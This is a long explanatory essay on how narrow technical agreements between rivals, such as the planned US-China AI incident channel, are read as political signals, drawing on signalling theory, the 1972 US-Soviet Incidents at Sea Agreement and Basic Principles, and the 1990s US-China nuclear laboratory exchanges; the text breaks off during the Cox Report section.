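# How narrow technical agreements are read as political signals, and how AI safety agreements can be written and announced to prevent misreading

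## What a narrow agreement is, and what it can reveal about intent

A narrow technical agreement is a commitment between rivals that covers one named activity and promises nothing about the rest of their relationship. Rivals in artificial intelligence (AI), both governments and companies, have begun to make such agreements, mostly about accidents, testing and human control. In September 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", in the Chinese foreign ministry's wording, which appears in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Newspapers could print that sentence under any of these headlines, all of them invented for illustration:

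- "Washington and Beijing call a truce in the AI race"
- "President gives ground to Beijing on AI"
- "China, falling behind, begs America for help"

The headlines contradict one another. One describes a truce, which implies that neither side lost, while another says Washington gave ground and a third says Beijing begged for the deal. Each also goes beyond the agreement's text, which commits the two governments to set up a channel and doesn't mention the AI race, chips or which side asked for the deal.

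Reframing is when a speaker presents an agreement (or "accord", which means the same thing below) as being about something wider than, or different from, what its text covers. Over-reading is when an observer draws a stronger conclusion about intent than the agreement's terms justify. Either can happen without the other. A minister who announces a hotline as the start of a new era has reframed it even if nobody believes him. An analyst who studies only the text and concludes that the rival has given up on winning has over-read it, even if every official described the hotline accurately.

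Whether a reading is too strong depends on the question the observer wants to answer, which varies by audience. The other party wants to know whether its rival will keep to the terms or is playing for time. Domestic opponents ask what their own government gave away. Allies worry that it traded their interests without telling them, investors want to know whether export rules on chips will loosen, and the public mostly wonders whether the danger is greater or smaller than it had thought. A hotline agreement is fair evidence that both signatories want to avoid accidents, but almost no evidence about export rules. Readings can differ even within one government. Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist, argues that perceptual biases and organisational interests shape which indicators observers find credible, and so expects political leaders and intelligence services to differ.

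### Signals, indices and cheap talk

Nobody can see an intention, so observers work from acts. A signal is an act from which they infer intentions that they cannot see. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), separated signals that an actor can send "on the cheap" from what he called indices. An index, as Snyder, in *Robert Jervis*, a profile of 2000, explains the term, is evidence of future behaviour that is too costly to fake, or too much a part of what the actor is. (Most later writers use "signal" for both.)

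A minister's statement that his country will report AI accidents to its rival is a signal in Jervis's sense, because it is easy to make whether or not the country means to follow through. A law that requires AI companies to report accidents to their own government comes closer to an index, because a government without such a law may have nothing to pass on. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major companies to report serious incidents.

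Cheap talk is the current name for a statement its maker can make without giving anything up, so that sincere and insincere parties can both make it. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, thought economists had been inconsistent about it, sometimes assuming that communication generally leads to efficient outcomes and sometimes that talk is never credible. They rejected both views. Whether talk is credible depends largely on how far the interests of speaker and listener overlap. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024) describe the extremes. If the two want exactly the same thing, the speaker can credibly reveal everything, and if one's gain is always the other's loss, talk achieves no more than babbling would.

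Most rivals are somewhere in between. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this case. A better-informed sender makes a report, and a receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The sender in effect divides the range of possible truths into intervals and reports only which interval the truth lies in. The more similar the two parties' preferences, the more information the report can convey.

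A simple numerical example shows why. Suppose a government's readiness to restrain its AI programme lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The rival tries to guess the true value, and the government wants that guess to be 0.1 too high. An exact figure would not be credible, because the government would inflate it and the rival would learn to discount it. But a report that says only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3" can be credible. After the low report the rival's best guess is 0.15, and after the high one it is 0.65. A government at exactly 0.3 would like a guess of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it is indifferent between the two reports. Governments below 0.3 prefer the low guess and those above it prefer the high one, so all of them report honestly. If the government wants to inflate the guess by 0.25 or more, no informative report is credible. Vague communiqués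 between rivals may therefore be about as precise as honest talk can get, even without constructive ambiguity, the practice of leaving wording vague on purpose so that parties who disagree can both sign.

The same reasoning explains how a hotline can be useful to governments that distrust each other. Their interests overlap a good deal when they discuss whether an intrusion was an accident, because neither wants to retaliate for a software fault. The overlap is only partial, since a government that attacked on purpose would also like to call it an accident. Talk will settle little about whether one government means to overtake the other, because their interests mostly conflict on that question.

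Trager, in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), gives another reason not to dismiss words. A threat over one issue can cause a breach across the whole relationship, so a state with little resolve has a reason not to bluff. Threats therefore carry information even though they are only words. This reasoning applies better to threats than to friendly technical agreements, because signing a hotline agreement is unlikely to cause a breach with the other signatory, though it could risk one with allies.

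Public statements also reach several audiences at once, which affects whether they are credible. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker who addresses two audiences, either separately or together. In the model, the credibility of a public statement depends on the sum of the speaker's incentives to be honest with each audience.

Suppose a government knows whether it wants its hotline to stay a hotline or lead to a wider deal. It gains 2 points if its rival understands its plan correctly, whichever plan it has. If its own legislature understands the plan correctly, the government gains 1 point when the plan is narrow and loses 1 point when it is wide. Speaking to legislators alone, it would claim "narrow" either way, so they would learn nothing. Speaking to the legislature and rival together, it gains 3 points from honesty if the plan is narrow and 1 if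 it is wide, so legislators can believe what they hear. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline. Now suppose the government loses 3 points instead of 1 when the legislature learns of a wide plan. Being honest in public about a wide plan then loses it 1 point overall, so it will claim "narrow" in every case. The rival could have believed a private statement, but has no reason to believe the public one. This is subversion, and Farrell and Gibbons suggest that it might leave treaty talks and summits without real content if every statement in them were public. For the same reason, the public statement "this is only a technical channel" becomes less informative as opposition at home to a wider deal grows.

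### What makes a signal costly

A costly signal is an act that an insincere party would lose too much by imitating. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways for leaders to send one. They can sink costs by incurring them up front, as in a troop mobilisation, or tie their hands by exposing themselves to a penalty if they later fail to follow through. That penalty is usually an audience cost, the domestic punishment for a leader who backs down in public, which Fearon had modelled in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). In the equilibria of the 1997 model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though the ability to do so raises the risk of war. Fearon found it puzzling that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to operate in all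 real cases.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two kinds of costly signal differ both in when the signaller bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on him keeping his word. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds. The examples in the table are invented.

| Mechanism | When the cost falls | Effect of keeping one's word | Example for an AI incident channel |
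|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | At the time of the signal | None | Buying and installing secure equipment |
| Reducible costs | At the time of the signal | Recovers some or all of the cost | A deposit that a third party returns once the promised tests are complete |
| Installment costs | Later | None | Paying a round-the-clock duty staff every year |
| Tied-hands costs | Later | Avoids the cost | A president's public promise, which opponents will use against him if he breaks it |

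By this accounting, most hotlines are weak signals. The equipment and staff cost very little compared with a national AI budget, and in Quek's experiments low-cost signals added no more credibility than free ones, except when the costs were reducible. The public promise may be a stronger signal, but it binds a leader only to its terms. A president who has promised to report AI accidents will suffer at home if he conceals one, but not if he builds a larger data centre, because he promised nothing about data centres. His promise is therefore evidence about whether he means to report accidents. Probably the easiest way to over-read it is to treat it as evidence of his intentions in the contest as a whole.

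An agreement can still work well as a commitment even if it reveals almost nothing about the character of those who made it. In the draft *International Institutions*, Martin (2010) lists creating commitments and serving as costly signals among the major ways international institutions might influence states, and observes that scholars had often confused the two.

### How far a signature should move an observer

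Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes "next to nothing" more exact. Suppose an observer gives a rival a 30% chance of being cooperative and a 70% chance of being hostile. A cooperative rival would sign the accord on offer with probability 0.9. A hostile one would sign with probability 0.7. The rival signs. The revised probability that it is cooperative is the share of all likely signatures that come from cooperative rivals:

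(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.27 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.36

Among a hundred such rivals, 30 would be cooperative, and 27 of those would sign. The other 70 would be hostile, and 49 of those would sign. Cooperative rivals would therefore account for 27 of the 76 signatures, or about 35.5%. After seeing a rival sign, the observer should raise the estimated chance that it is cooperative by less than six percentage points, from 30%.

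Suppose the accord instead contained something a hostile rival would hate, so that the probability of such a rival signing was only 0.2. Then 14 of the 70 hostile rivals would sign, the total would fall to 41 signatures, and the share from cooperative rivals would rise to about 66%. This rise comes entirely from hostile rivals being less willing to sign, since the observer's starting belief and the cooperative rivals' behaviour are the same as before.

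Over-reading means treating an accord that a hostile rival would sign with probability 0.7 as if it were one that rival would sign with probability 0.2. The observer raises their estimate by 36 points when the evidence justifies fewer than six. The conclusion alone rarely reveals this mistake, since an observer who started at 60% would be right to end at 66% after the first accord. The mistake is in the size of the change, which is hard to check because commentators seldom say where they started.

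The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two signing probabilities, which is about 1.3 for 0.9 to 0.7 and 4.5 for 0.9 to 0.2. If the accords were independent evidence, their ratios would multiply, and about six of the weaker sort would shift an observer's view as much as one of the stronger. The real number is higher, because a hostile rival that signs one accord to avoid accidents will sign the next for the same reason, so later signatures add very little.

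When nearly everybody signs, a refusal is more informative than a signature, so refusals deserve more attention than they get. If cooperative rivals sign with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.7, 24 of the hundred rivals refuse, and only three of those are cooperative. A refusal therefore lowers the observer's estimate that a rival is cooperative from 30% to 12.5%, a much larger change than a signature produces.

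### Why a hostile rival usually signs too

The probabilities 0.9 and 0.7 are made up, but there are good reasons to think that most narrow accords are closer to that pair than to 0.9 and 0.2. These accords help avoid accidents, which benefits a party whatever its intentions. According to VOA, in 2026 the United States and China both treat advanced AI as a strategic advantage, and both face the risk that an autonomous system could trigger a cyberattack or a crisis that neither intended. A government determined to win the AI race has as much reason to fear a war started by a software fault as one that would happily share the gains. Each party also gives up little by signing, since the accord leaves it free to keep competing.

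The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026, before a further round of talks in Shenzhen, that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI even as they cooperate on its risks, as Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told The Straits Times that President Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve such discussions. Chan also thought a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If Chan is right about Trump's motive, a critic who takes the talks for a sign of weakness is mistaking confidence for weakness. But a government that feared it was losing might agree to the same talks, and an outsider could not tell from the signature alone which motive lay behind it.

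A hostile rival may even have extra reasons to sign, such as good publicity or a chance to learn how the other side handles a crisis. If those reasons made a hostile rival more likely to sign than a cooperative one, say with a probability of 0.95 compared with 0.9, then seeing the rival sign would lower the observer's estimate that it is cooperative from 30% to 29%.

The exceptions are agreements that, whatever their subject, demand something a government with bad intentions would be reluctant to give. For example, an accord might cover only one kind of test but let foreign inspectors into the laboratories where a government keeps its best models. A government with something to hide would probably stay out, so signing reveals a good deal about intent. The usual historical comparison is with acts that went well beyond signing an agreement, such as the Soviet withdrawals from Afghanistan and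 eastern Europe at the end of the Cold War. A Soviet leadership bent on expansion is unlikely to have made those withdrawals for show.

Diplomats use the term "confidence-building measure" for a limited step, such as notification or observation, that demands little of either side and is meant to reduce fear and miscalculation between rivals. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, for example, the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other states agreed to give each other 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. An officer who sees a large force gathering can be calmer if notice was given, and should be more worried than he would have been before 1975 if it wasn't. The measure helps in both situations because it makes troop movements easier to interpret, and it doesn't require the officer to think well of the other side.

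The "confidence" in "confidence-building measure" is confidence about what a particular movement means, but someone who reads the term in a news report may well take it to mean confidence in the rival's good will. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, used the term carefully when he spoke about the American–Chinese talks. VOA reports that he thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure. He also thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could allow.

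### Harm in both directions

Suppose a government has decided to relax security at its AI laboratories once it thinks its rival is more likely to be cooperative than hostile. If it correctly estimates a 36% chance that the rival is cooperative, it keeps security in place. If it over-reads the signature and estimates 66%, it relaxes security, although the rival will be hostile nearly two times in three. Such false reassurance can also have less visible effects, such as an intelligence service moving its analysts to other work or an ally ceasing to prepare for a breach.

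The opposite harm begins with critics who read the agreement as evidence about their own government. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 30% chance that the government is giving in to the rival. Suppose also that a government that was giving in would sign a hotline agreement with probability 0.9, and a firm one with probability 0.8, since firm governments want to avoid accidents too. The signature should then raise the critic's estimate from 30% to about 33%. A critic who announces that it proves surrender has made the same leap as the optimist, but about a different government. If he persuades the legislature, it may forbid the channel or cut off its funding. The country then loses a protection against accidents that was worth having whether or not the rival was cooperative.

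Jervis's work only partly supports leaning towards the kinder reading. By Snyder's account, he found that decision-makers tend to see what they expect to see and overestimate how far their opponents intend the harm they cause. But Jervis also held that perceptual biases work in both directions and that real conflicts of interest often exist alongside the misperceptions. He did not think one side could escape the problem simply by adopting conciliatory policies on its own, and he advised leaders to watch for the likely sources of misperception in themselves. Costlier signals do not entirely remove the difficulty either. *Decoding Intentions*, a summary from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, recommends costly signals to AI policymakers but grants that they can be noisy and confuse some audiences.

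False reassurance can also lead to backlash. Officials, or the press on their behalf, might present a hotline as proof of trust, only for the rival to steal a chip design or restrict an export some months later. If the agreement didn't cover these acts, the rival has broken no terms, but people who were told the two sides trusted each other will feel betrayed. Their legislators may then vote to close the hotline when relations are bad and a misunderstood accident would be most dangerous.

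## The 1972 agreements on incidents at sea and on basic principles

US President Richard Nixon met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Moscow in the last week of May 1972, and their governments signed nearly a dozen agreements. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 25 May set rules for naval officers to follow when their ships and aircraft came close to the other side's. The Basic Principles of Relations, signed four days later, described how the two countries ought to treat each other in general. The two agreements are useful to compare because the same governments made them at the same meeting, during the hopeful period of eased tension known as détente. The two navies were still meeting under the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 2018, but by 1980 many Americans remembered the Basic Principles as a promise that Moscow had broken.

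### Rules for ships in close company

During the 1960s the Soviet Union built an ocean-going navy, which often encountered the American one. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes nearly a decade of low passes by aircraft, mock attacks and deliberate bumping. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes by the aircraft carrier USS Essex in the Norwegian Sea, then crashed while attempting another, killing its crew. In the Sea of Japan, Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS Walker, which had manoeuvred to stop them disrupting flight operations on a nearby carrier. A carrier usually has to hold a steady course into the wind while aircraft take off and land, so a ship that cuts across its bow can halt the flying or cause a collision.

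The United States proposed talks on incidents at sea in the spring of 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The negotiators met in Moscow in October 1971 and finished in Washington a few days before the summit. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, the agreement requires warships to take steps to avoid collisions and not to interfere with the other side's formations. A ship that shadows another must stay far enough away not to endanger or embarrass it. Neither side may simulate attacks on the other's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights at their bridges, and pilots may not perform aerobatics over them. Each side must also give notice, normally three to five days ahead, of any action that could endanger ships or aircraft.

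A captain who misjudges what the other ship is about to do can easily cause a collision, so in 1974 the two navies adopted their own code to supplement the international signals. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to its commanders, prints the full table of signals. "UY1 – 120" means a ship is preparing to launch or recover aircraft on a course of 120 degrees. "RT9 – 6" means it will cross astern of the other ship at a distance of 600 metres. The other captain answers "ZL1" if he has understood and "ZL3" if he hasn't.

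Complaints go through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and then to a yearly meeting of officers from both navies. The instruction states that the exchanges with the attaché "are not diplomatic protests and should not be characterized as such". A government that wants to make a diplomatic protest must use diplomatic channels. The first meeting, in May 1973, produced a protocol that forbids simulated attacks on merchant ships and other non-military vessels.

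The negotiators left out two large matters. According to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the Americans insisted on having no rules for encounters between submarines, and the Navy's instruction says that the agreement covers a submarine only while it is on the surface. A submerged submarine would lose its concealment if it signalled its movements. The Soviets also wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships and aircraft, which the US Navy opposed. Moss, a historian writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, thinks the agreement was possible only because Moscow accepted general rules of conduct instead, with a promise that the two sides could return to the question. Forty-five years later they still hadn't settled it. The agreement is therefore vague enough that two captains can disagree in good faith about whether a ship stayed "well clear", and their navies can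 argue about it at the yearly meeting.

### How far the incidents fell

Pedrozo reports that two years after the agreement entered into force, incidents had fallen from 100 a year to 40. He took the figures from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, and doesn't say who counted the incidents or what qualified as one.

Other evidence supports a fall in incidents but doesn't confirm its size. John Lehman, the American secretary of the navy, said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s, but the Federation of American Scientists, which quotes him, gives no numbers. Bogart (2018) reviews David Winkler's history of the agreement, which runs to 2016, and says it lists over 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies. At 40 incidents a year, the Soviet navy alone would have reached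 300 in less than eight years, so either the rate kept falling or the two counts use different definitions.

American commanders now have to report every possible violation promptly. If that made them report more than they had before 1972, the true fall in incidents was larger than the recorded one. But the fleets may have met less often. Moss reports that Winkler blamed the earlier incidents partly on the Vietnam War, which had brought American and Soviet ships close together. American forces left Vietnam in 1973, which could have reduced the number of incidents even without an agreement.

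The record also comes mostly from one side. A review published by Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, praises Winkler's fairness but faults him for using virtually no Russian sources. A halving of incidents is therefore plausible, but the exact figures are uncertain.

Individual episodes are better evidence. During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean, each fleet supporting its own allies. Pedrozo says no serious incident occurred between them and gives the agreement part of the credit.

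### The reviews after Afghanistan

In the spring of 1980, a few months after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, the United States sent a landing ship, USS Harlan County, to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that the Americans complained of six violations between 11 and 18 April, and that two more incidents followed before the end of the month. The yearly review was due to open in Moscow on 12 May. Defense Department officials had already considered postponing it or moving it to a neutral city because of Afghanistan, and now the head of the Navy was considering postponement too.

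M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, persuaded American officials not to postpone the review meeting. He argued that if they did, Moscow could claim that the agreement had been breached and would have to be renegotiated. He also pointed out that the review existed to deal with complaints like the Harlan County incidents. Postponing it over Afghanistan would have been issue linkage, which means making progress on one matter depend on another, and the agreement did not cover land wars. The American delegation went to Moscow and raised the incidents there.

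The Americans instead showed their displeasure by scaling back the social events around the meetings. They declined the lavish programme outside Moscow, and their annoyed hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The Americans also planned more modest outings for visiting Soviet delegates, who had toured New York and Newport in 1979 but in 1981 saw the Smithsonian museums and a home-and-garden store in the Virginia suburbs. The meetings themselves remained cordial. Lehman told reporters in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at the yearly meeting, "those practices stopped". The Americans had in turn changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers after Soviet officers complained.

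The agreement faced a harder test after 1 September 1983, when Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, near Sakhalin Island. The Soviet Navy then harassed American and Japanese ships taking part in the recovery operation. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) quotes Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, as saying that the Americans protested under the agreement and the Soviets stopped. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth found the Soviet delegates very conciliatory at the 1984 review. Both men were Americans looking back, so their accounts are better evidence of what Soviet ships did than of why they did it.

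By then, according to the abstract of Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, the reviews had become the only direct contact between the two militaries, and officers used them to discuss concerns beyond seamanship. Captain Edward Melanson, who served on the American delegation, thought his own side saw the agreement as technical while the Soviet Navy saw it as political, because it gave that navy a relationship with the Americans that the other Soviet services lacked. The political reading did no obvious harm and, if Melanson was right, gave the Soviet Navy an extra reason to keep to the rules.

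The agreement had limits. In February 1988 two Soviet warships rammed two American ships in the Black Sea, in waters Moscow claimed as its own. The agreement applies only outside territorial waters, and the governments dealt with the dispute through a separate understanding on the right of passage. Moss also mentions breaks of several years in the reviews since the Cold War, although the navies met in 2017 and again in Moscow in July 2018. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) described the reviews as professional discussions of how the agreement had worked over the past year.

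### One text, two readings

The Basic Principles were much broader. In the preamble, the two governments wished to place their relations "on the firmest possible basis" (American Presidency Project, *Basic Principles of Relations*). They promised to do their utmost to avoid military confrontations and to prevent situations that could dangerously worsen relations. They also agreed that trying to gain a "unilateral advantage" at the other's expense was inconsistent with these aims, and that each would recognise the other's security interests on the basis of equality. Other articles dealt with trade, science and culture, and the eleventh of the twelve disclaimed any special rights in world affairs. None of the articles defined a unilateral advantage or provided a forum for complaints about one.

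According to American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy*, Moscow drafted the declaration of Basic Principles and Washington accepted it without significant changes. The entry describes the declaration as papering over the conflicts of interest at the heart of the rivalry, and so "bound to bring disappointment". The two governments nevertheless gave it prominence. Within days, their ambassadors to the United Nations asked for it to be circulated as an official document of the Security Council (Malik and Bush, 1972, *Letter dated 2 June 1972*). A 1973 agreement on arms negotiations, published in the United Nations treaty series, named the Principles as one of its starting points.

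Soviet leaders cared most about the word "equality", which they took to mean that the Americans had finally recognised them as a power of the same rank, with the same right to allies and interests around the world. Georgy Arbatov, the director of Moscow's institute for the study of the United States, listed the Principles first among the new accords in February 1973. In *Arbatov on Soviet-American Relations* he described them as essentially formulating principles of international law. The Principles also committed both governments to "peaceful coexistence", which in Soviet doctrine ruled out war between the two systems but allowed the ideological struggle to continue, including support for revolutionary movements abroad.

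American officials cared more about restraint. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, saw the Principles as a standard that Washington could use to judge Soviet conduct and to justify resisting violations. He wrote in his memoirs that they were not a legal contract. Moscow therefore gave the text more legal weight than Washington did, while Washington expected it to restrain Soviet behaviour in places it never named.

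The difference soon became public. In 1975 the Soviet Union armed one side in Angola's civil war and supported the Cuban troops who fought for it. In 1977 and 1978 it airlifted weapons to Ethiopia, where Cuban troops helped repel a Somali invasion. Many Americans thought the Soviet government was exploiting détente to gain ground. Brezhnev saw no contradiction, and told a party congress in February 1976 that détente did not abolish the laws of the class struggle. Less than a week later President Gerald Ford said he no longer used the word "détente". After the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay considering a new arms treaty, and little remained of the policy the Principles had announced.

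Alexander George, an American political scientist, called the Principles a pseudo-agreement in *Managing U.S.-Soviet Rivalry* (1983) because the wording suggested that the two governments had agreed on rules for their competition when they hadn't. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in *Détente and Confrontation* (1985) that each government had its own conception of détente and failed to understand the other's, and that Americans applied a double standard. For example, the United States had also backed factions in Angola and had worked to draw Egypt away from Moscow, and both could equally be called seeking a unilateral advantage.

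The charge of betrayal had some basis, because the Soviet government had promised restraint in general terms, and an invasion is hard to reconcile with any version of that promise. But people had over-read the agreement earlier, when they took the 1972 signature as evidence that Moscow would stop helping revolutionary movements. The Soviet government had written the text, and could comfortably sign it without intending to stop.

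### What narrow wording explains

Lack of attention is a weak explanation for why the naval agreement lasted, even if its narrowness helped. The agreement was never a secret. The secretary of the navy and the commander of the Soviet fleet signed it formally in Moscow, and Lehman later praised it at a news conference. It received little notice in 1972 mainly because, as Moss says, the arms control agreements at the same summit overshadowed it. One of those, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, was among the most closely watched agreements of the Cold War and still lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Obscurity may have made it easier for the Pentagon to go ahead with the 1980 review, but there is no evidence in the record that it did.

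Narrowness is a more plausible explanation for the agreement's survival, partly because it made complaints possible to settle. If an American captain said that a Soviet ship had aimed its guns at him, the two navies could look at the film. The Navy's instruction describes clear video as "by far the most convincing evidence of a violation" and also asks for a chronology and a chart. No film could have shown whether the Soviet Union was seeking a unilateral advantage in Angola. Winkler also considers the attaché channel and the yearly meetings essential to the agreement's survival, according to a review reprinted by Khabarhub, a Nepali news site.

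But the two navies also had strong interests in common, which might have made the agreement work even with looser wording. According to the same review, both feared that an inexperienced young officer might provoke a showdown between the superpowers. Pedrozo adds that both wanted free access to the world's oceans. Zhang, a Chinese historian, is more sceptical. In an article for the Wilson Center, he concludes from American records of the negotiations that each government cared more about reducing incidents in ways that suited its other strategic aims. In his view the agreement "merely changed the form of confrontation". That would be a serious criticism of the Basic Principles, but the naval agreement was meant only to make the confrontation safer.

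The shared interest and the narrow scope are hard to separate, because the negotiators set the scope by removing whatever they couldn't agree on. The clearest example is submerged submarines, which were well within the subject of incidents at sea. An underwater collision could be as dangerous as one on the surface, but the negotiators couldn't reach an agreement on submerged submarines.

Experience with China suggests that a narrow subject is not enough by itself. In 1998 the United States and China signed an agreement to consult on military safety at sea. Three years later a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane, and in 2009 Chinese vessels forced an American surveillance ship, USNS Impeccable, to make an emergency stop. Pedrozo attributes such incidents to a basic disagreement over whether foreign militaries may operate in the waters off China's coast. The comparison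 is imperfect because the 1998 agreement set up consultations without detailed rules like those of 1972, and Chinese civilian vessels did much of the harassing.

The remaining explanation is that less was at stake at sea. Compliance did require less, since a Soviet captain gave up very little by pointing his guns elsewhere, whereas real restraint in Africa would have meant abandoning allies. But failure was still dangerous, because a collision could have led to shooting between nuclear powers. An agreement that is easy to keep and dangerous to break will probably last however it is worded. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a partial counterexample to this explanation, since it limited weapons that both governments cared about and its specific terms held for thirty years. One treaty can't settle the matter, but it suggests that exact terms help even when compliance means giving up something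 important.

People read the signing of the naval agreement as a statement about rank, even though its terms were narrow. Pedrozo argues that it raised the Soviet Navy's prestige at home and abroad, and he opposes a similar agreement with China partly because it would imply that the Chinese navy was an equal. Admiral Gary Roughead, then head of the US Navy, rejected such an agreement with China in 2011. He thought the ordinary rules for avoiding collisions were adequate, and that saying the two navies needed something more "almost defines the type of relationship" between them.

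## The American–Chinese nuclear laboratory exchanges and the Cox Report, 1994–1999

From 1994 the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, ran a small programme with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, to show its scientists how to guard nuclear material. This meant sharing some technical knowledge, so the programme was easier to present as a leak than an agreed signal code between ships, which reveals almost nothing about how the ships work. The programme stopped in early 1999, after a committee of the House of Representatives under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

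### A small programme on guarding nuclear material

In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a deputy assistant secretary of state, asked the Department of Energy, which oversees the laboratories, to open contacts with Chinese weapons scientists. Prindle (1998), who managed Sandia's China projects, writes in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* that Einhorn suggested starting with arms control and nonproliferation. Hecker (2026) adds, in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, that the plan grew out of more than a decade of visits between the two countries' scientists. Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, toured a civilian institute near Beijing in March 1994 and found its nuclear security lax or non-existent.

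Washington had other motives. China had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, and American officials suspected that Chinese organisations were still helping Pakistan's nuclear programme. They also wanted China to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which it did in 1996. Marco Di Capua, a Livermore physicist, describes these aims in his chapter of *The Cox Committee Report* (1999), a Stanford University assessment by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues.

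The exchanges dealt mainly with the protection, control and accounting of nuclear material, the locks, sensors and bookkeeping that show whether any uranium or plutonium has gone missing. The scientists also worked on ways to monitor a test ban, models of how material spreads through the atmosphere, and export controls. At a workshop in August 1997, American scientists explained how their laboratories help the government decide which nuclear technologies to control. Eighteen Chinese scientists travelled 28 hours to Beijing to attend. Prindle reports that the American embassy considered the workshop its "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear programme.

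The largest joint project opened on 21 July 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, about 45 kilometres from Beijing. The two sides fitted out a vault-type room containing nuclear material to show Chinese officials and plant managers how a modern security system works. The Chinese supplied the material and the instruments for measuring it, and the Americans supplied sensors, accounting software and a computer that displayed entries and alarms. Scientists from both countries also wrote a bilingual primer on the subject. The programme was cheap. Each government paid its own costs, and at its peak the American side employed the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each laboratory.

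### Controls on both sides

A group of officials from the State, Energy and Defense departments, the arms control agency and the White House approved each subject in advance. Counterintelligence officers at Livermore checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors. They also warned American travellers about attempts to draw information out of them, and questioned the travellers when they came home. Members of delegations to China travelled together, brought their own interpreters and spoke English even if they knew Chinese. Chinese visitors to the laboratories could not enter areas where classified work took place, except the director's office, which protocol required them to see.

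The Chinese were cautious too. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of the seismic signals from mining explosions, which would have helped both countries tell a mine blast from a nuclear test. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run China's tests, declined because it feared the data might help the Americans calculate how powerful those tests had been.

Hecker, who supported cooperation, thought the American controls were too strict. He had wanted the programme to include basic science and the safety of the weapons themselves, but the State Department limited it to nonproliferation and safeguards, and Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with Chinese weapons scientists. His complaint is useful evidence that the controls had some effect, because he was not trying to defend the controls.

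Officials also foresaw that the public might misread the programme. Di Capua reports that the State Department did not want the contacts to suggest that America was supporting China's nuclear weapons effort. He also says the organisers recognised the risk that a mishap, "real or perceived", could end the programme or the careers of the scientists in it.

### From satellites to warheads

The espionage case began in 1995, when a "walk-in", an informant who approaches an intelligence service uninvited, gave the CIA a secret Chinese document that predated the programme. The document, dated 1988, contained information about the W-88, the most advanced American warhead. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a review for lawmakers, reports that investigators suspected a leak from Los Alamos between 1984 and 1988. If they were right, the leak happened at least six years before Einhorn's request.

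The House set up the Cox Committee in June 1998 to investigate whether two American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. John Spratt, a Democratic member, wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* that the staff learned of the W-88 loss only in mid-October. The committee heard testimony about the loss on two days, so its record on the subject was much thinner. Lewis Franklin, a former intelligence analyst who wrote another chapter of the Stanford assessment, counted 35 pages on nuclear weapons in a public report of about 900. The committee's five Republicans and four Democrats adopted the classified version unanimously on 30 December, according to the Congressional Research Service.

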